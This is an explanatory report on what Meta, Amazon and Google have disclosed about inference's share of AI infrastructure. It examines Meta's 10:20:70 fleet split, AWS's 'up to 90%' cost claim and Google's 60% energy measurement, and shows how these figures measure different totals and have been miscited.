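# What Meta and Amazon have disclosed about the inference share of AI infrastructure

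## What does "the inference share of AI infrastructure" mean?

AI companies use their machines mainly for training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the trained model to produce predictions or answers. The inference share of AI infrastructure is the fraction of some total that goes to inference, and published figures use different totals.

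Three large technology companies have published such a figure. Meta's *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) puts inference at roughly 70% of the power capacity of the company's AI infrastructure. *Amazon EC2 Inf1 Instances*, a product page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, puts inference at up to 90% of the cost of developing and running machine learning applications. Google's *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) found that inference accounted for about 60% of the energy used for machine learning.

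The Meta figure is a share of electrical capacity, the AWS figure is a share of spending, and the Google figure is a share of electricity consumed. All three could therefore be true of a single company in the same year.

### Four phases in the life of a model

A recommendation model, for example, orders the posts in a social media feed. When a user opens the app, the model scores candidate posts by how likely the user is to click on them, and the app shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that recommendation models use more than half of Meta's training cycles and 60% of its inference resources.

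Wu and colleagues divide the work behind a model like this into four phases. In data processing, machines store records of who clicked on what, and researchers turn them into features, the descriptions of users and posts that the model takes as input. For certain large tasks at Meta, delivering all this data to the training machines took more power than the training did.

In experimentation, researchers look for a better ranking model by training many trial versions. Half of the trial runs in Meta's research cluster took 1.5 GPU-days or less (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day), and 99% took 24 or less. Promising versions move on to the training phase, which uses production data that is more recent, more plentiful and richer in features. The median production run took about three GPU-days.

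Then the model goes into service, and inference begins. Each prediction needs very little computation, but Meta's models were making trillions of them a day.

Companies keep retraining models in production because old data, such as last week's clicks, is a poor guide to new posts. Meta retrained the models behind its Search service every hour and its translation models every week. The split between training and inference for any one model therefore depends heavily on how often the company retrains it and how often people use it. Both happen often with a feed-ranking model, so one cannot guess its inference share from the size of its audience alone.

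Patterson and colleagues use two phases, training and inference, instead of four, and include research, development and testing in them along with production. A trial run that Meta would classify as experimentation therefore counts as training at Google.

### Where the boundaries blur

The first difficulty is that models are retrained on live data. Yu and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a training cluster continuously updates the model from incoming clicks and sends the new parameters to a separate inference cluster. Because the two jobs run on different machines, one can tell them apart by which building or rack the power goes to. But the model can change faster than the updates can be copied. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, more than 10% of the model's embedding tables (learned lists of numbers for each user and item) changed within ten minutes, while sending a tenth of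 a 200-terabyte model over a common type of data-centre network takes over 26 minutes. Yu and colleagues therefore built a system that trains on the inference machines themselves, whose ordinary processors were never more than about 20% busy. A power meter on such a machine gives one reading for both jobs, and a company that classified its work by cluster would count all of it as inference.

Evaluation is also hard to classify, because it runs the same computation as serving but no user receives the result. Before a new version of a model replaces the old one, engineers run it on data it has not seen and compare its predictions with what users did. In an energy breakdown for one of Meta's recommendation models, Wu and colleagues put evaluation in the same category as online training, which is continuous training on recent data.

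A newer case comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates new answers. Generating the answers is technically inference and uses inference software, but its only purpose is training.

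Generation is also a large part of the work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), collects measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the answers were longer. These are shares of time, not energy, and they describe setups in which the update waits for all the answers to arrive. A company that classified its work by software would count about half of such a run, or much more, as inference. From here on, this report defines training as whatever computes a model's parameters, which includes the whole run.

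### Five totals that one can divide

**Power capacity** is the electrical power set aside for a group of machines, in megawatts (MW), whether or not they draw it. A utility knows how large a connection a data centre has requested, but only the operator knows which machines do inference. Even a disclosed total can be ambiguous. OpenAI has put its end-of-2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, treats this as most likely the power of the computing equipment alone. It gives a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the equipment's own capacity would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

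**Energy use** is the electricity the machines use over a period, in megawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the hours of running by the number of processors, the average power of each, and a factor for the building's overheads. Again, the operator can measure this best, though not perfectly. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) note in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that a building's main meter captures everything but makes it hard to attribute energy to particular components, while readings from individual chips allow the attribution but can miss part of the load. Google could separate training from inference because it could tell the two kinds of run apart on its AI chips. Outsiders mostly have to estimate, since companies do not disclose energy data systematically.

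**Operational carbon footprint** is energy multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply, and excludes emissions from manufacturing the machines. Inference's share of carbon can differ greatly from its share of energy because carbon intensity varies by location. Patterson and colleagues give 0.088 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour for Google's Oklahoma data centre, against an average of 0.429 for data centres in 2020. If a company used equal amounts of electricity for training and inference, but trained everything in Oklahoma and served its users from average sites, inference would be 50% of its energy and 83% of its carbon. Outsiders can estimate the carbon share if they know the energy use and location, but the energy figure has to come from the operator.

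**Cost** is what someone pays for the machines, so it depends on who is paying. A cloud customer knows its own bill. The cloud provider sees all its customers' bills, but a bill for rented machines may not show what the customer used them for. Outsiders estimate costs from financial reports. Epoch AI used a reported $4.5 billion of revenue and a 40% gross margin for the AI developer Anthropic in 2025 to estimate that inference cost about $2.7 billion. Reported training costs were $4.1 billion, so inference was about 40% of the combined total. This estimate assumes that the entire difference between revenue and gross profit was spent on inference.

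**Arithmetic operations** are the multiplications and additions that the chips perform. Counting them is a poor way to estimate energy use or cost. Machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the operations at Google but only 10% to 15% of the company's energy use, according to Patterson and colleagues. A vast majority of the experiments that Wu and colleagues examined at Meta ran at only 30% to 50% GPU utilization, and Epoch AI notes that final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so a dollar spent on experiments can buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Only the company running the chips can count operations directly, so everyone else starts from the chips' rated speed and guesses how much of it was in use.

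### From capacity to energy

Converting a share of capacity into a share of energy takes one further piece of information, the average draw of each group of machines as a fraction of its capacity. Write c for a group's share of capacity and u for its average draw, with the subscripts i for inference and t for training. Then

inference share of energy = c_i·u_i / (c_i·u_i + c_t·u_t)

The number of hours cancels out, and so do the building's overheads if they are the same for both groups. The two shares are therefore equal if and only if u_i and u_t are equal.

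Here is an invented fleet, with numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| | Power capacity | Share of capacity | Average draw | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 60 MW | 60% | 50%, or 30 MW | 45% |
| Training | 40 MW | 40% | 90%, or 36 MW | 55% |
| Total | 100 MW | 100% | 66 MW | 100% |

Inference has most of the capacity but uses less than half of the energy. With this division of capacity, that happens whenever inference's average power draw per unit of capacity is less than two thirds of training's.

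A gap like this is to be expected, because inference machines need enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day and then sit partly idle at night, while a training run can continue around the clock. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that by 2030 AI servers will run at 80% utilisation when training and 20% when doing inference. Utilisation here means a server's average computing load over the year as a share of its maximum. They add that verifiable data on inference are lacking.

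Those percentages cannot go straight into the formula, because an idle server still draws power. The laboratory's main assumption is that it draws 20% of its rated maximum. If we assume for simplicity that a fully busy server draws exactly its rated power, an inference server at 20% utilisation averages 36% of its rating (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), and a training server at 80% averages 84%. The training server's utilisation is four times as high, but its average power as a share of its rating is only 2.3 times as high. With these values, and capacity equal to rated power, inference in the invented fleet would account for 39% of the energy.

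The laboratory's forecast is sensitive to such assumptions. In its alternative scenario, raising both the idle power and the inference utilisation to 30% increases forecast electricity use by all US data centres in 2030 from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours, with the same installed machines and power capacity.

The share also depends on what counts as part of the total. Adding 25 MW of data processing to the invented fleet raises total capacity to 125 MW and lowers the inference share from 60% to 48%, though the inference machines haven't changed. Real accounts have the same problem. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute that it spread over several years. Inference is 38% of the total without the research item and 31% with it.

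### Who uses the number

Forecasters of electricity demand need the split because training and inference machines draw power differently, but they disagree on what it is. Smith and colleagues, relying on the market research firm Omdia, attribute about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024 to training, falling to roughly 20% in 2030, which leaves inference with a clear majority throughout. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on planning data centres and power grids together, puts inference at a minority of AI compute energy today, which is hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' figures. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites historical estimates of between 35% and 60% for inference, all from before the mass use of chatbots, and a projection by the equipment maker Schneider Electric of 85% by 2028.

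The inference share matters for chip demand because it determines how many of the world's chips are available to answer users. Epoch AI estimated that the chips installed at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per second from a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request involves. Chips that developers reserve for training reduce that supply.

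The inference share also limits how much computing a developer has left for building its next model. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development (which includes training). Research and development had the larger share the year before. A developer could in principle move some inference capacity back to research, but it may not be able to reassign capacity that a cloud company uses to serve the developer's models to its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity changes its estimates of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10% to 25%.

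## What did Meta's 2022 paper measure?

Meta's 70% figure comes from a paper about carbon emissions. Wu and colleagues posted *Sustainable AI* in October 2021 under the name Facebook AI, and published a revised version at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, in 2022. They argue that work on AI's carbon footprint had focused too much on training single large models, and that a full account should also cover data storage, experimentation, serving and the manufacture of the machines. The fleet's inference share is a side detail, given in the caption of a diagram of the phases of model development, and the paper's carbon estimates do not depend on it.

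### Four splits of three totals

The paper divides AI work between training and inference in four places, with four different results.

| What the split divides | What it covers | Data processing | Experimentation and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | Meta's AI fleet | left out | 30% (10% + 20%) | 70% |
| Energy use | one model, RM1 | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Operational carbon footprint | five models, RM1 to RM5 | left out | about 50% | about 50% |
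| Operational carbon footprint | one model, LM | left out | 35% | 65% |

The fleet figure splits the infrastructure Meta devoted to experimentation, training and inference 10:20:70. Wu and colleagues call this breakdown "rough". It has no category for data processing, although *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (2021), also from Meta, lists the power used for this work as a constraint on training capacity. If data processing took the same share of the fleet's capacity as of RM1's energy, inference would have 48% of the fleet instead of 70%.

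The energy figure covers only RM1, one of Meta's recommendation models. Without data processing, inference would account for 40 of the remaining 69 parts, or 58%, of RM1's energy use.

The carbon figures cover RM1, four other recommendation models, and LM, a language model that Meta used for translation. The method is clearer for these figures. Wu and colleagues measured each model's energy use, added 10% for building overhead, and used the local carbon intensity to convert the total to emissions. They separately counted offline training (trial runs and training on historical data), online training and inference.

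These carbon shares depend on the period chosen. Wu and colleagues counted online training and inference only over the time that offline training took. Suppose that, over this period, a model causes 25 tonnes of emissions from offline training, 25 from online training and 50 from inference, giving an inference share of 50%. If Meta continued online training and inference for a second period of the same length without repeating the offline training, the share over both periods would be 57%. Wu and colleagues' choice is reasonable for a company that starts training the next version as soon as it finishes the last one, because offline training then never stops.

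Inference's share of LM's footprint also depends on how efficiently Meta ran the model. Meta cut the resources needed to serve LM by a factor of more than 800 by storing frequently used results, moving the model to GPUs, using lower-precision numbers and rewriting some of the software. The move to GPUs alone cut them tenfold. The paper does not specify whether the 65% describes the model after this work. If it does, undoing just the GPU step would raise inference to about 95% of LM's footprint, with no change in users or training.

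### How the splits get merged

One caption in the paper gives two easily confused ratios, each with three parts ending in inference. The 10:20:70 ratio divides the whole fleet's capacity and starts with experimentation, while 31:29:40 divides the energy of a single model, RM1, and starts with data processing. The paper never gives a split of Meta's total AI energy or carbon.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, measured the energy 88 models use when they run. In their introduction they wrote that Meta had attributed "approximately one-third" of its internal, end-to-end machine learning carbon footprint to inference, and the rest to data management, storage and training. None of the four splits gives inference a third. The most likely source is the RM1 figure. It is the only one with a data phase, and Wu and colleagues also describe it as "end-to-end". If so,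 Luccioni and colleagues reported energy as carbon, one model's split as the whole company's, and 40% as a third. Their measurements do not rely on this number, but anyone who takes it from their introduction will think that inference is a minority of Meta's AI footprint.

Other publications correctly cite the fleet figure as power capacity but compare it with Google's split, which measures energy. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) introduces it with "Similarly" directly after Google's split. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, also sets the two side by side in its white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), and adds that inference at Meta was more than three times training. That ratio compares 70 for inference with 20 for training and leaves out experimentation. Since the experiments are also training runs, the ratio of inference to all training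 is 70 to 30, or about 2.3.

### Why recommendation dominated the fleet

Whether the four splits can all be right depends on which models Meta ran, and in those years it ran mostly recommendation models. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019) reports that such models took up to 79% of AI inference cycles in a production data centre, and that three classes of them took up to 65%. *Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems* (2020) puts their share across the fleet at over 80% of inference cycles and over 50% of training demand.

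Part of the reason is volume, since opening a feed requires many predictions each time and few people translate posts that often. The other part is that better ranking of advertisements and posts directly raises revenue, especially when advertisers pay per click, as *Accelerating Recommender Systems via Hardware "scale-in"* (2020) points out. Meta therefore had good reason to use more computing for each prediction, and its recommendation models grew 20-fold in size between 2019 and 2021.

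### Do the splits fit together?

Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that the six models in their carbon analysis accounted for a "vast majority" of the computing Meta used for inference. Each model's inference share is either 50% or 65%, so no weighted average of the six can reach 70%.

A realistic mix of models falls well short of that share. Suppose that recommendation models do 80% of the inference and that everything else has the same split between training and inference as LM. For every 100 units of inference, there would be 80 units of training for recommendation models and about 11 for the rest, so inference would be 52% of the total. Even if models outside the six did a tenth of the inference and needed no training, the share would still be only 55%.

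The figures are compatible, because 70% is a share of capacity and the others are shares of carbon, but the gap of up to 18 percentage points still needs an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that Meta sized its inference fleet for the busiest hours. By the conversion formula given earlier, 70% of capacity becomes 50% of energy if inference machines draw 43% as much power per unit of capacity as training machines do. It also becomes 50% of carbon if both use equally clean electricity. The 43% figure is plausible, as Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030 gave the same ratio (36% against 84%), although they do not describe Meta.

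The way Meta used its servers may have widened the gap. At quiet times, it made up to 25% of its web servers available for other work, including offline training. If it did the same with inference servers, their capacity would count as inference even though some of their energy went to training. However, GPU utilisation in Meta's experiments was low, so part of the training fleet was also far from fully used.

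The two accounts may also classify machines differently. In the carbon analysis, online training counts as training. If the fleet figure counts the machines that do online training as inference, a recommendation model with 50% inference and 20% online training would appear as 70% inference. The paper does not explain how it classified these machines.

Rounding could close some of the gap but probably not all of it. If Wu and colleagues rounded the fleet shares to the nearest ten, inference could have been as low as 65%. Inference also accounts for 58% of RM1's energy, excluding data processing, compared with half in the carbon split, and Wu and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. If every recommendation model were like RM1, inference's share in the realistic mix would be 59%, still six points below 65%.

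### What the paper does not disclose

Wu and colleagues do not date the fleet split. It is from October 2021 at the latest, but it could describe a single day or a yearly average. They also do not explain how they measured it. They could have added up the rated power of the servers or the power budgets of the racks, and the two methods could give different results. The appendices cover other subjects, such as fault tolerance, self-supervised learning and the emissions from training models on users' phones. The authors do describe their method for the phone emissions in detail.

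The paper also does not give the size of the fleet. It reports that Meta's data centres used 7.17 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2020 but not how much of that went to AI, so readers cannot convert the 70% into megawatts.

It is also unclear how the 2022 paper counted shared servers. According to *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021), the company's data centres had relied primarily on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, and CPUs remained valuable for many inference tasks after accelerators arrived. A CPU server can rank posts for part of the day and do unrelated work for the rest. Training depended mainly on GPUs, which are easier to identify as AI equipment. Counting every CPU server that did some inference would therefore raise the inference share, while counting only dedicated machines would lower it.

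### Which way was the share moving?

Over 18 months, Meta's training capacity grew 2.9-fold and its inference capacity 2.5-fold. This suggests that inference was slowly losing share. Suppose the period ended with the 30:70 split, and call the final capacity 100. Then at the start

training = 30 / 2.9 = 10.3

inference = 70 / 2.5 = 28.0

inference share = 28.0 / (28.0 + 10.3) = 73%

The calculation assumes that 30:70 describes the end of the period. If it describes the beginning, the share still fell, from 70% to 67%.

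What "training capacity" includes matters more. The calculation applies the 2.9-fold growth to both experimentation and production training. If the figure covers only production training, the result depends on how fast experimentation grew, which Wu and colleagues do not report. In that case, inference was gaining share if experimentation grew less than about twofold.

The calculation also works only if both growth figures are in the same unit as the 30:70 split, which is doubtful. The growth chart in the 2021 version has an axis labelled "AI System Capacity", with no unit. *Sustainable Computing & the MLPerf Project*, a 2024 slide deck by Wu, shows the power footprint of Meta's AI rising by only 18% over two years. That is hard to reconcile with power capacity growing at least 2.5-fold in 18 months, unless the periods were different or much of the new capacity was unused. The chart may instead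 have measured computing capability, which can grow much faster than power as chips improve. In that case, the 73% would hold only if training and inference hardware had become more efficient at the same rate.

Other figures from the period also suggest that inference's share was falling, though they don't confirm the exact number. *Accelerating Recommender Systems* cites annual growth at Facebook of 3.3-fold for training and twofold for inference. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) reports that the computing used for training rose more than fourfold over an earlier 18-month period. At the pace in Wu and colleagues' paper, though, inference's share would still have taken about four and a half years to fall from 70% to 60%.

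Inference capacity also grew faster than the number of predictions. Meta's daily predictions more than doubled in three years. If they had exactly doubled at an even pace, they would have grown about 1.4-fold in 18 months, while capacity grew 2.5-fold. Capacity per prediction would then have risen by a factor of nearly 1.8, most likely because the recommendation models were getting much larger. The inference load therefore rose partly because Meta chose to use larger models, and only partly because people used its apps more.

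### What Meta has published since

Meta's later work mostly repeats the 2022 results. *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024) puts the ratio of training to inference carbon at about 1 to 2 for the translation model and 1 to 1 for a recommendation model, both of which come from the 2022 paper. It adds that the ratio depends on how often a company needs to develop new models. The article also includes a chart of power capacity by phase, but the text doesn't discuss or date the chart, so it can't be used to establish a trend. Wu's slides reuse the 2022 carbon chart.

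*Beyond Efficiency* reports that training Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's large language models, caused more than six times the carbon emissions of training its predecessor, Llama 2 70B. The three largest recommendation tasks still needed up to three times the training resources of a large language model. Wu and colleagues expected inference to spend less time on the embedding look-ups typical of recommendation as Meta deployed generative AI widely. Bigger training runs lower the inference share and more serving raises it, but the article doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the net effect.

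Recommendation's share of Meta's AI inference may have fallen. It used 79% of AI inference cycles in 2018, and Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it used 60% of inference resources. But "cycles" and "resources" may not be the same measure, and neither figure shows how much computing goes to training versus inference.

In August 2025 EPRI still used 10:20:70 as its figure for Meta, which suggests that it knew of no newer one. EPRI called the disclosure "relatively outdated" and noted that it might predate Meta's move into very large language models.

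## What does Amazon's "up to 90%" rest on?

Amazon's figure comes from a series of product announcements in which AWS cites only its customers as the source. The figure has been 90% since 2018, but AWS has changed what it is a percentage of.

### How the wording changed

On 28 November 2018, at its annual conference, AWS launched Elastic Inference, which let customers attach a slice of a GPU to a cheap general-purpose machine instead of renting a whole GPU. In the press release, Amazon (2018) stated that inference makes up most of the cost and complexity of using machine learning in production, and that customers spend nine dollars on it for each dollar of training. According to AIwire's *AWS Rolls 'Inferentia' Chip Amid Raft of New ML Services, Technologies*, Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, said on stage that day that inference can drive up to 90% of the compute costs of machine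 learning applications.

The nine-to-one spending ratio sounds like a typical figure, while "up to 90%" is a maximum. If both described the same customers and costs, the average would equal the maximum, which is possible only if every customer spent exactly 90% on inference. That is hard to believe, so either one of the statements was imprecise or they covered different costs. AWS has since kept to the weaker claim, "up to 90%".

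In December 2019 AWS launched Inf1 instances, virtual machines that customers rent by the hour and that run on Inferentia, a chip AWS designed for inference. Jeff Barr, AWS's chief evangelist, announced them in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update* and wrote that inference can account for up to 90% of the cost of customers' machine learning work, "according to what they have told us". He did not mention any analysis of their bills.

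Brian Hall, a marketing vice president at AWS, repeated the figure that week in an interview that AWS sponsored. SiliconANGLE's *AWS revs machine-learning train with custom silicon, new SageMaker goodies* (2019) reports that he also promised Inf1 would cut costs by up to 90% for people doing inference. Barr's post said each inference would cost up to 40% less than on AWS's existing G4 machines. Hall may have had a different comparison in mind, but AWS was clearly quick to use the number 90 at this launch.

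On its Inf1 product page, AWS uses a broader total, the infrastructure spending for both developing and running machine learning applications. It says that up to 90% of this is "often" on inference, which makes it unclear whether 90% is a maximum or a typical value. AWS has updated its performance figures for Inf1 since the launch, raising the saving per inference from up to 40% to up to 70%, but the 90% figure is unchanged from 2018.

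The most recent version is about computing power, not money. Digital Watch's *AWS scales AI with inference-focused systems*, a summary of how AWS runs inference for AI assistants and agents, puts inference at up to 90% of "AI computing power". That phrase could mean capacity, energy or arithmetic operations, and it may be Digital Watch's own.

Amazon's "up to 90%" is best read as a rule of thumb, because Amazon has described it as a share of different totals. The cost of running machine learning in production leaves out trial runs, the cost of developing and running applications includes them, and the cost of "machine learning work" could even include paying people to label data. If inference were exactly 90% of a customer's production costs, it would be less than 90% of the product page's total as soon as the customer spent anything on experiments. Meta's fleet figure also depends on the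 total used. Inference is 70% of power capacity when experimentation is included, and would be 78% without it.

### What "up to" allows

AWS has not disclosed how many customers it heard from, which years they were describing, how they separated training from inference, or how much their answers varied. The last omission is the most serious. "Up to 90%" would be true even if one of ten customers with equal budgets spent 90% on inference and the other nine spent 40%, in which case the average would be 45% and most of the money would go to training.

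AWS also had good commercial reason to quote its most extreme examples, and it could do so truthfully by saying "up to". It made these statements while promoting products that cut the cost of inference, which save customers more when inference is a larger share of their bill. AWS advertised Elastic Inference as saving up to 75% compared with a dedicated GPU. A 75% saving would cut the total bill by 68% for a customer with a 90% inference share, but by only 38% for a customer with a 50% share.

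Still, the figure could be right for many customers. AWS sells training too, and promoted new training machines in the same 2018 press release. It also designed a chip for inference, which would have been an odd investment if its customers spent little on inference.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the GPUs that AWS rents out, gave a similar figure in March 2019. He estimated that inference accounts for 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale, according to AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019). His estimate probably adds little independent support for Amazon's figure. He gave it in the week that AWS announced the G4 instances, which use an Nvidia GPU optimised for inference, so the two companies were promoting the same product. AIwire also gives no basis for the number.

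### Paying for idle machines

*Increasing performance and reducing the cost of MXNet inference using Amazon SageMaker*, an AWS post, explains how inference could come to cost so much. The post must date from late 2019 or later because it reports tests of G4 instances, which Amazon made generally available that September (Amazon, 2019).

The explanation is mainly that customers pay for capacity they don't use. AWS designs its standalone GPU instances for training, which processes hundreds of examples at a time. Most inference handles one request at a time, as it arrives, and uses only a little of the GPU, but the customer pays for the whole machine. Customers also have to choose a machine big enough for whatever the model needs most, whether GPU, CPU or memory, so they often pay for more of the other two than they can use.

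One customer, Peter Jones, head of AI engineering at Autodesk Research, said in the 2018 press release that Elastic Inference would help eliminate the cost of idle GPU capacity. He estimated the saving at 75%, though this is a testimonial that Amazon selected.

The post's example is a model that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. The post reports running it on 50 images using several kinds of machine, and calculates the rent for keeping each machine on all year. It doesn't list the cost of training separately. The last column below assumes a training cost of $1,226, chosen to give the first machine an inference share of 90%.

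| Rented machine | Time for 50 images | Rent for a year | Inference share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2.xlarge (a whole GPU) | 19.6 seconds | $11,037.60 | 90% |
| g4dn.xlarge (a newer GPU) | 15.7 seconds | $6,447.36 | 84% |
| c5.large with an attached accelerator | 20.8 seconds | $2,514.12 | 67% |

The c5.large with an accelerator takes 6% longer than the p2.xlarge and costs 77% less. A customer who switches to it gets the same predictions from the same model, but inference falls from 90% of the cost to 67%.

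The effect of idle time is even larger. If the customer had a million images a year to classify, or about one every 32 seconds, the p2.xlarge would be busy for 109 of the year's 8,760 hours at the speed in the test, just over 1% of the time. At AWS's price per image, those hours would cost about $137. If the customer could pay for only those hours, inference would be 10% of the total cost instead of 90%.

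The same machine could classify 80 million images a year for the same rent, so we can infer almost nothing from the 90% share about how much the customer uses the model.

The assumed training cost is far too high for this example. AWS estimates that the whole exercise, including training, costs about $10. The cost is low because the customer starts with a model someone else has trained and only adapts it to pictures of food. With $10 of training, a year of inference would be 99.9% of the total cost on the p2.xlarge and 99.6% on the cheaper machine. Small applications built on existing models can therefore easily exceed Amazon's "up to 90%", partly because their costs don't include the original training.

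### How cost became demand

Researchers have used the AWS figure as evidence about energy. A year before publishing Google's own measurement, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues wrote in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that most companies use more energy serving a model than training it. As support, they cited an Nvidia estimate that inference is 80% to 90% of the machine learning "workload" and an AWS claim that it is 90% of machine learning "demand" in the cloud.

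They cite Barr's post for the AWS claim, and it gives the figure as up to 90% of customers' costs. They cite George Leopold's article about the G4 launch for the Nvidia estimate. AIwire carried what appears to be the same article, and in that version the 80% to 90% is also a share of cost.

Saying that inference takes 90% of spending across the whole cloud is a much stronger claim than saying it takes up to 90% of customers' costs. Suppose one customer spends $100, 90% of it on inference, and another spends $900, 30% of it on inference. Inference then takes up to 90% of customers' costs, but only 36% of their combined spending.

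Inference's share of cost can also differ from its share of energy, because an idle machine costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. If an idle machine draws 20% of its maximum power, as Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers, the p2.xlarge in the example of the customer with a million images uses as much energy in a year as it would in about 1,840 hours at full power. If the customer trained on the same kind of machine and kept it fully busy, $1,226 would buy 973 hours of training. Inference would then be 90% of the cost but only 65% of the energy. Serving would still take more energy than training, which is Patterson and colleagues' general point, but 90% would overstate its share.

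Patterson and colleagues go on to make an argument that depends on the exact number. If training takes 10% of machine learning energy and serving takes 90%, a model that needs twice the energy to train could still reduce total emissions by cutting serving energy by 20%, because total energy would fall from 100 units to 92 (20 for training and 72 for serving). However, the total only falls if inference makes up more than five sixths of it, or about 83%. At 80%, the bottom of Nvidia's range, total energy would rise by 4%, and at the 60% that Google later measured, by 28%. The paper presents the split as a hypothetical, and the rest of it is about training, so its main results don't depend on the split.

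Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) stay closer to the original wording in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*. They write that inference accounts for "up to 90% of the costs", but cite a 2020 publication by Thomas instead of AWS. Their own analysis counts the operations in a single prediction and doesn't use the figure. A reader of both papers could easily think that AWS, Nvidia and Thomas had each measured the same thing, but neither paper describes a measurement by any of them.

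### What Amazon has disclosed since

By 2025 Jassy was chief executive of Amazon. CRN's *Andy Jassy* reports that in his letter to shareholders that April, he wrote that training still accounted for a large amount of total AI spending, but that "inference will represent the overwhelming majority of future AI cost". He reasoned that customers train their models periodically but run them constantly.

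This seems inconsistent with inference having taken 90% of AI spending since 2018. The most likely explanation is that Jassy was talking about a different total. In 2018 he was describing the costs of machine learning applications, such as fraud detection or image recognition. Total AI spending in 2025 also included spending by companies that build large language models, much of it on training. Anthropic, which runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, spent more on training than on inference that year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 2018 statement may well have been true of many AWS customers, but it is not evidence of inference's share of total AI spending in 2025.

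A year later, in March 2026, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) still described inference as "ultimately expected" to bring in more revenue than model training.

Amazon now discloses much more about the size of its AI business. In a long extract from Jassy's next letter, published in April 2026, Amazon reported that AWS's AI revenue had passed $15 billion a year and that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. The extract does not split either figure between training and inference.

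Jassy's comments to investors don't show whether inference's share is rising or falling. In February 2026, he said inference has to become cheaper for companies to use AI as widely as they want, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. CRN's *AWS Says AI Is Driving New Wave Of Cloud Spending* reports that in April he described both inference and post-training (further training after a model's main training run) as scaling up.

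Outsiders can no longer learn much about the inference share from the type of chip, either. In 2019 Barr suggested that customers train models on GPU instances and then move them to Inf1, so a count of the Inferentia chips in use would have given a minimum for inference. Amazon's main AI chip is now Trainium, which handles both training and inference. Bedrock, AWS's main service for running AI models, does most of its inference on Trainium. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips to "train and serve" its Claude models, according to a glossary that Amazon published in 2026. In its first-quarter results that year, Amazon announced that Anthropic would get up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, without splitting the figure between training and inference.

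## How do the Meta and Amazon figures compare with Google's?

Patterson and colleagues found that inference took about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning, and training about two fifths. Google's figure is the best supported of the three because the company has published its method. Amazon has not explained how its customers worked out their numbers, and Meta has not explained how it divided its fleet.

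### How Google measured the split

Patterson and colleagues first measured the energy used by all the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and GPUs in Google's data centres, along with the servers and networking equipment dedicated to them. These accelerators ran virtually all of Google's training and most of its inference. Google could tell training runs from inference runs, so it could divide this energy directly between the two.

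The rest of the inference ran on CPUs in ordinary servers, which also do much other work. To estimate its energy use, Patterson and colleagues turned to Google-Wide Profiling, which samples what software the company's servers are running. They used these samples to find how much CPU time went to inference software libraries, then converted that time into energy with readings from server power sensors. They did not need to do this for training, because Google did no significant training on CPUs alone.

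Google's calculation covered research, development and testing as well as production, and included data centre overheads such as cooling. It was done retroactively for one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning took between 10% and 15% of the company's energy in each of those weeks. The blog post that announced the results, *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), gives the same split for each year, with three fifths for inference and two fifths for training. A chart in the slides for a later talk, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022), shows inference at under 9% of Google's total energy use and training at under 6%, which is the same split applied to the 15% maximum.

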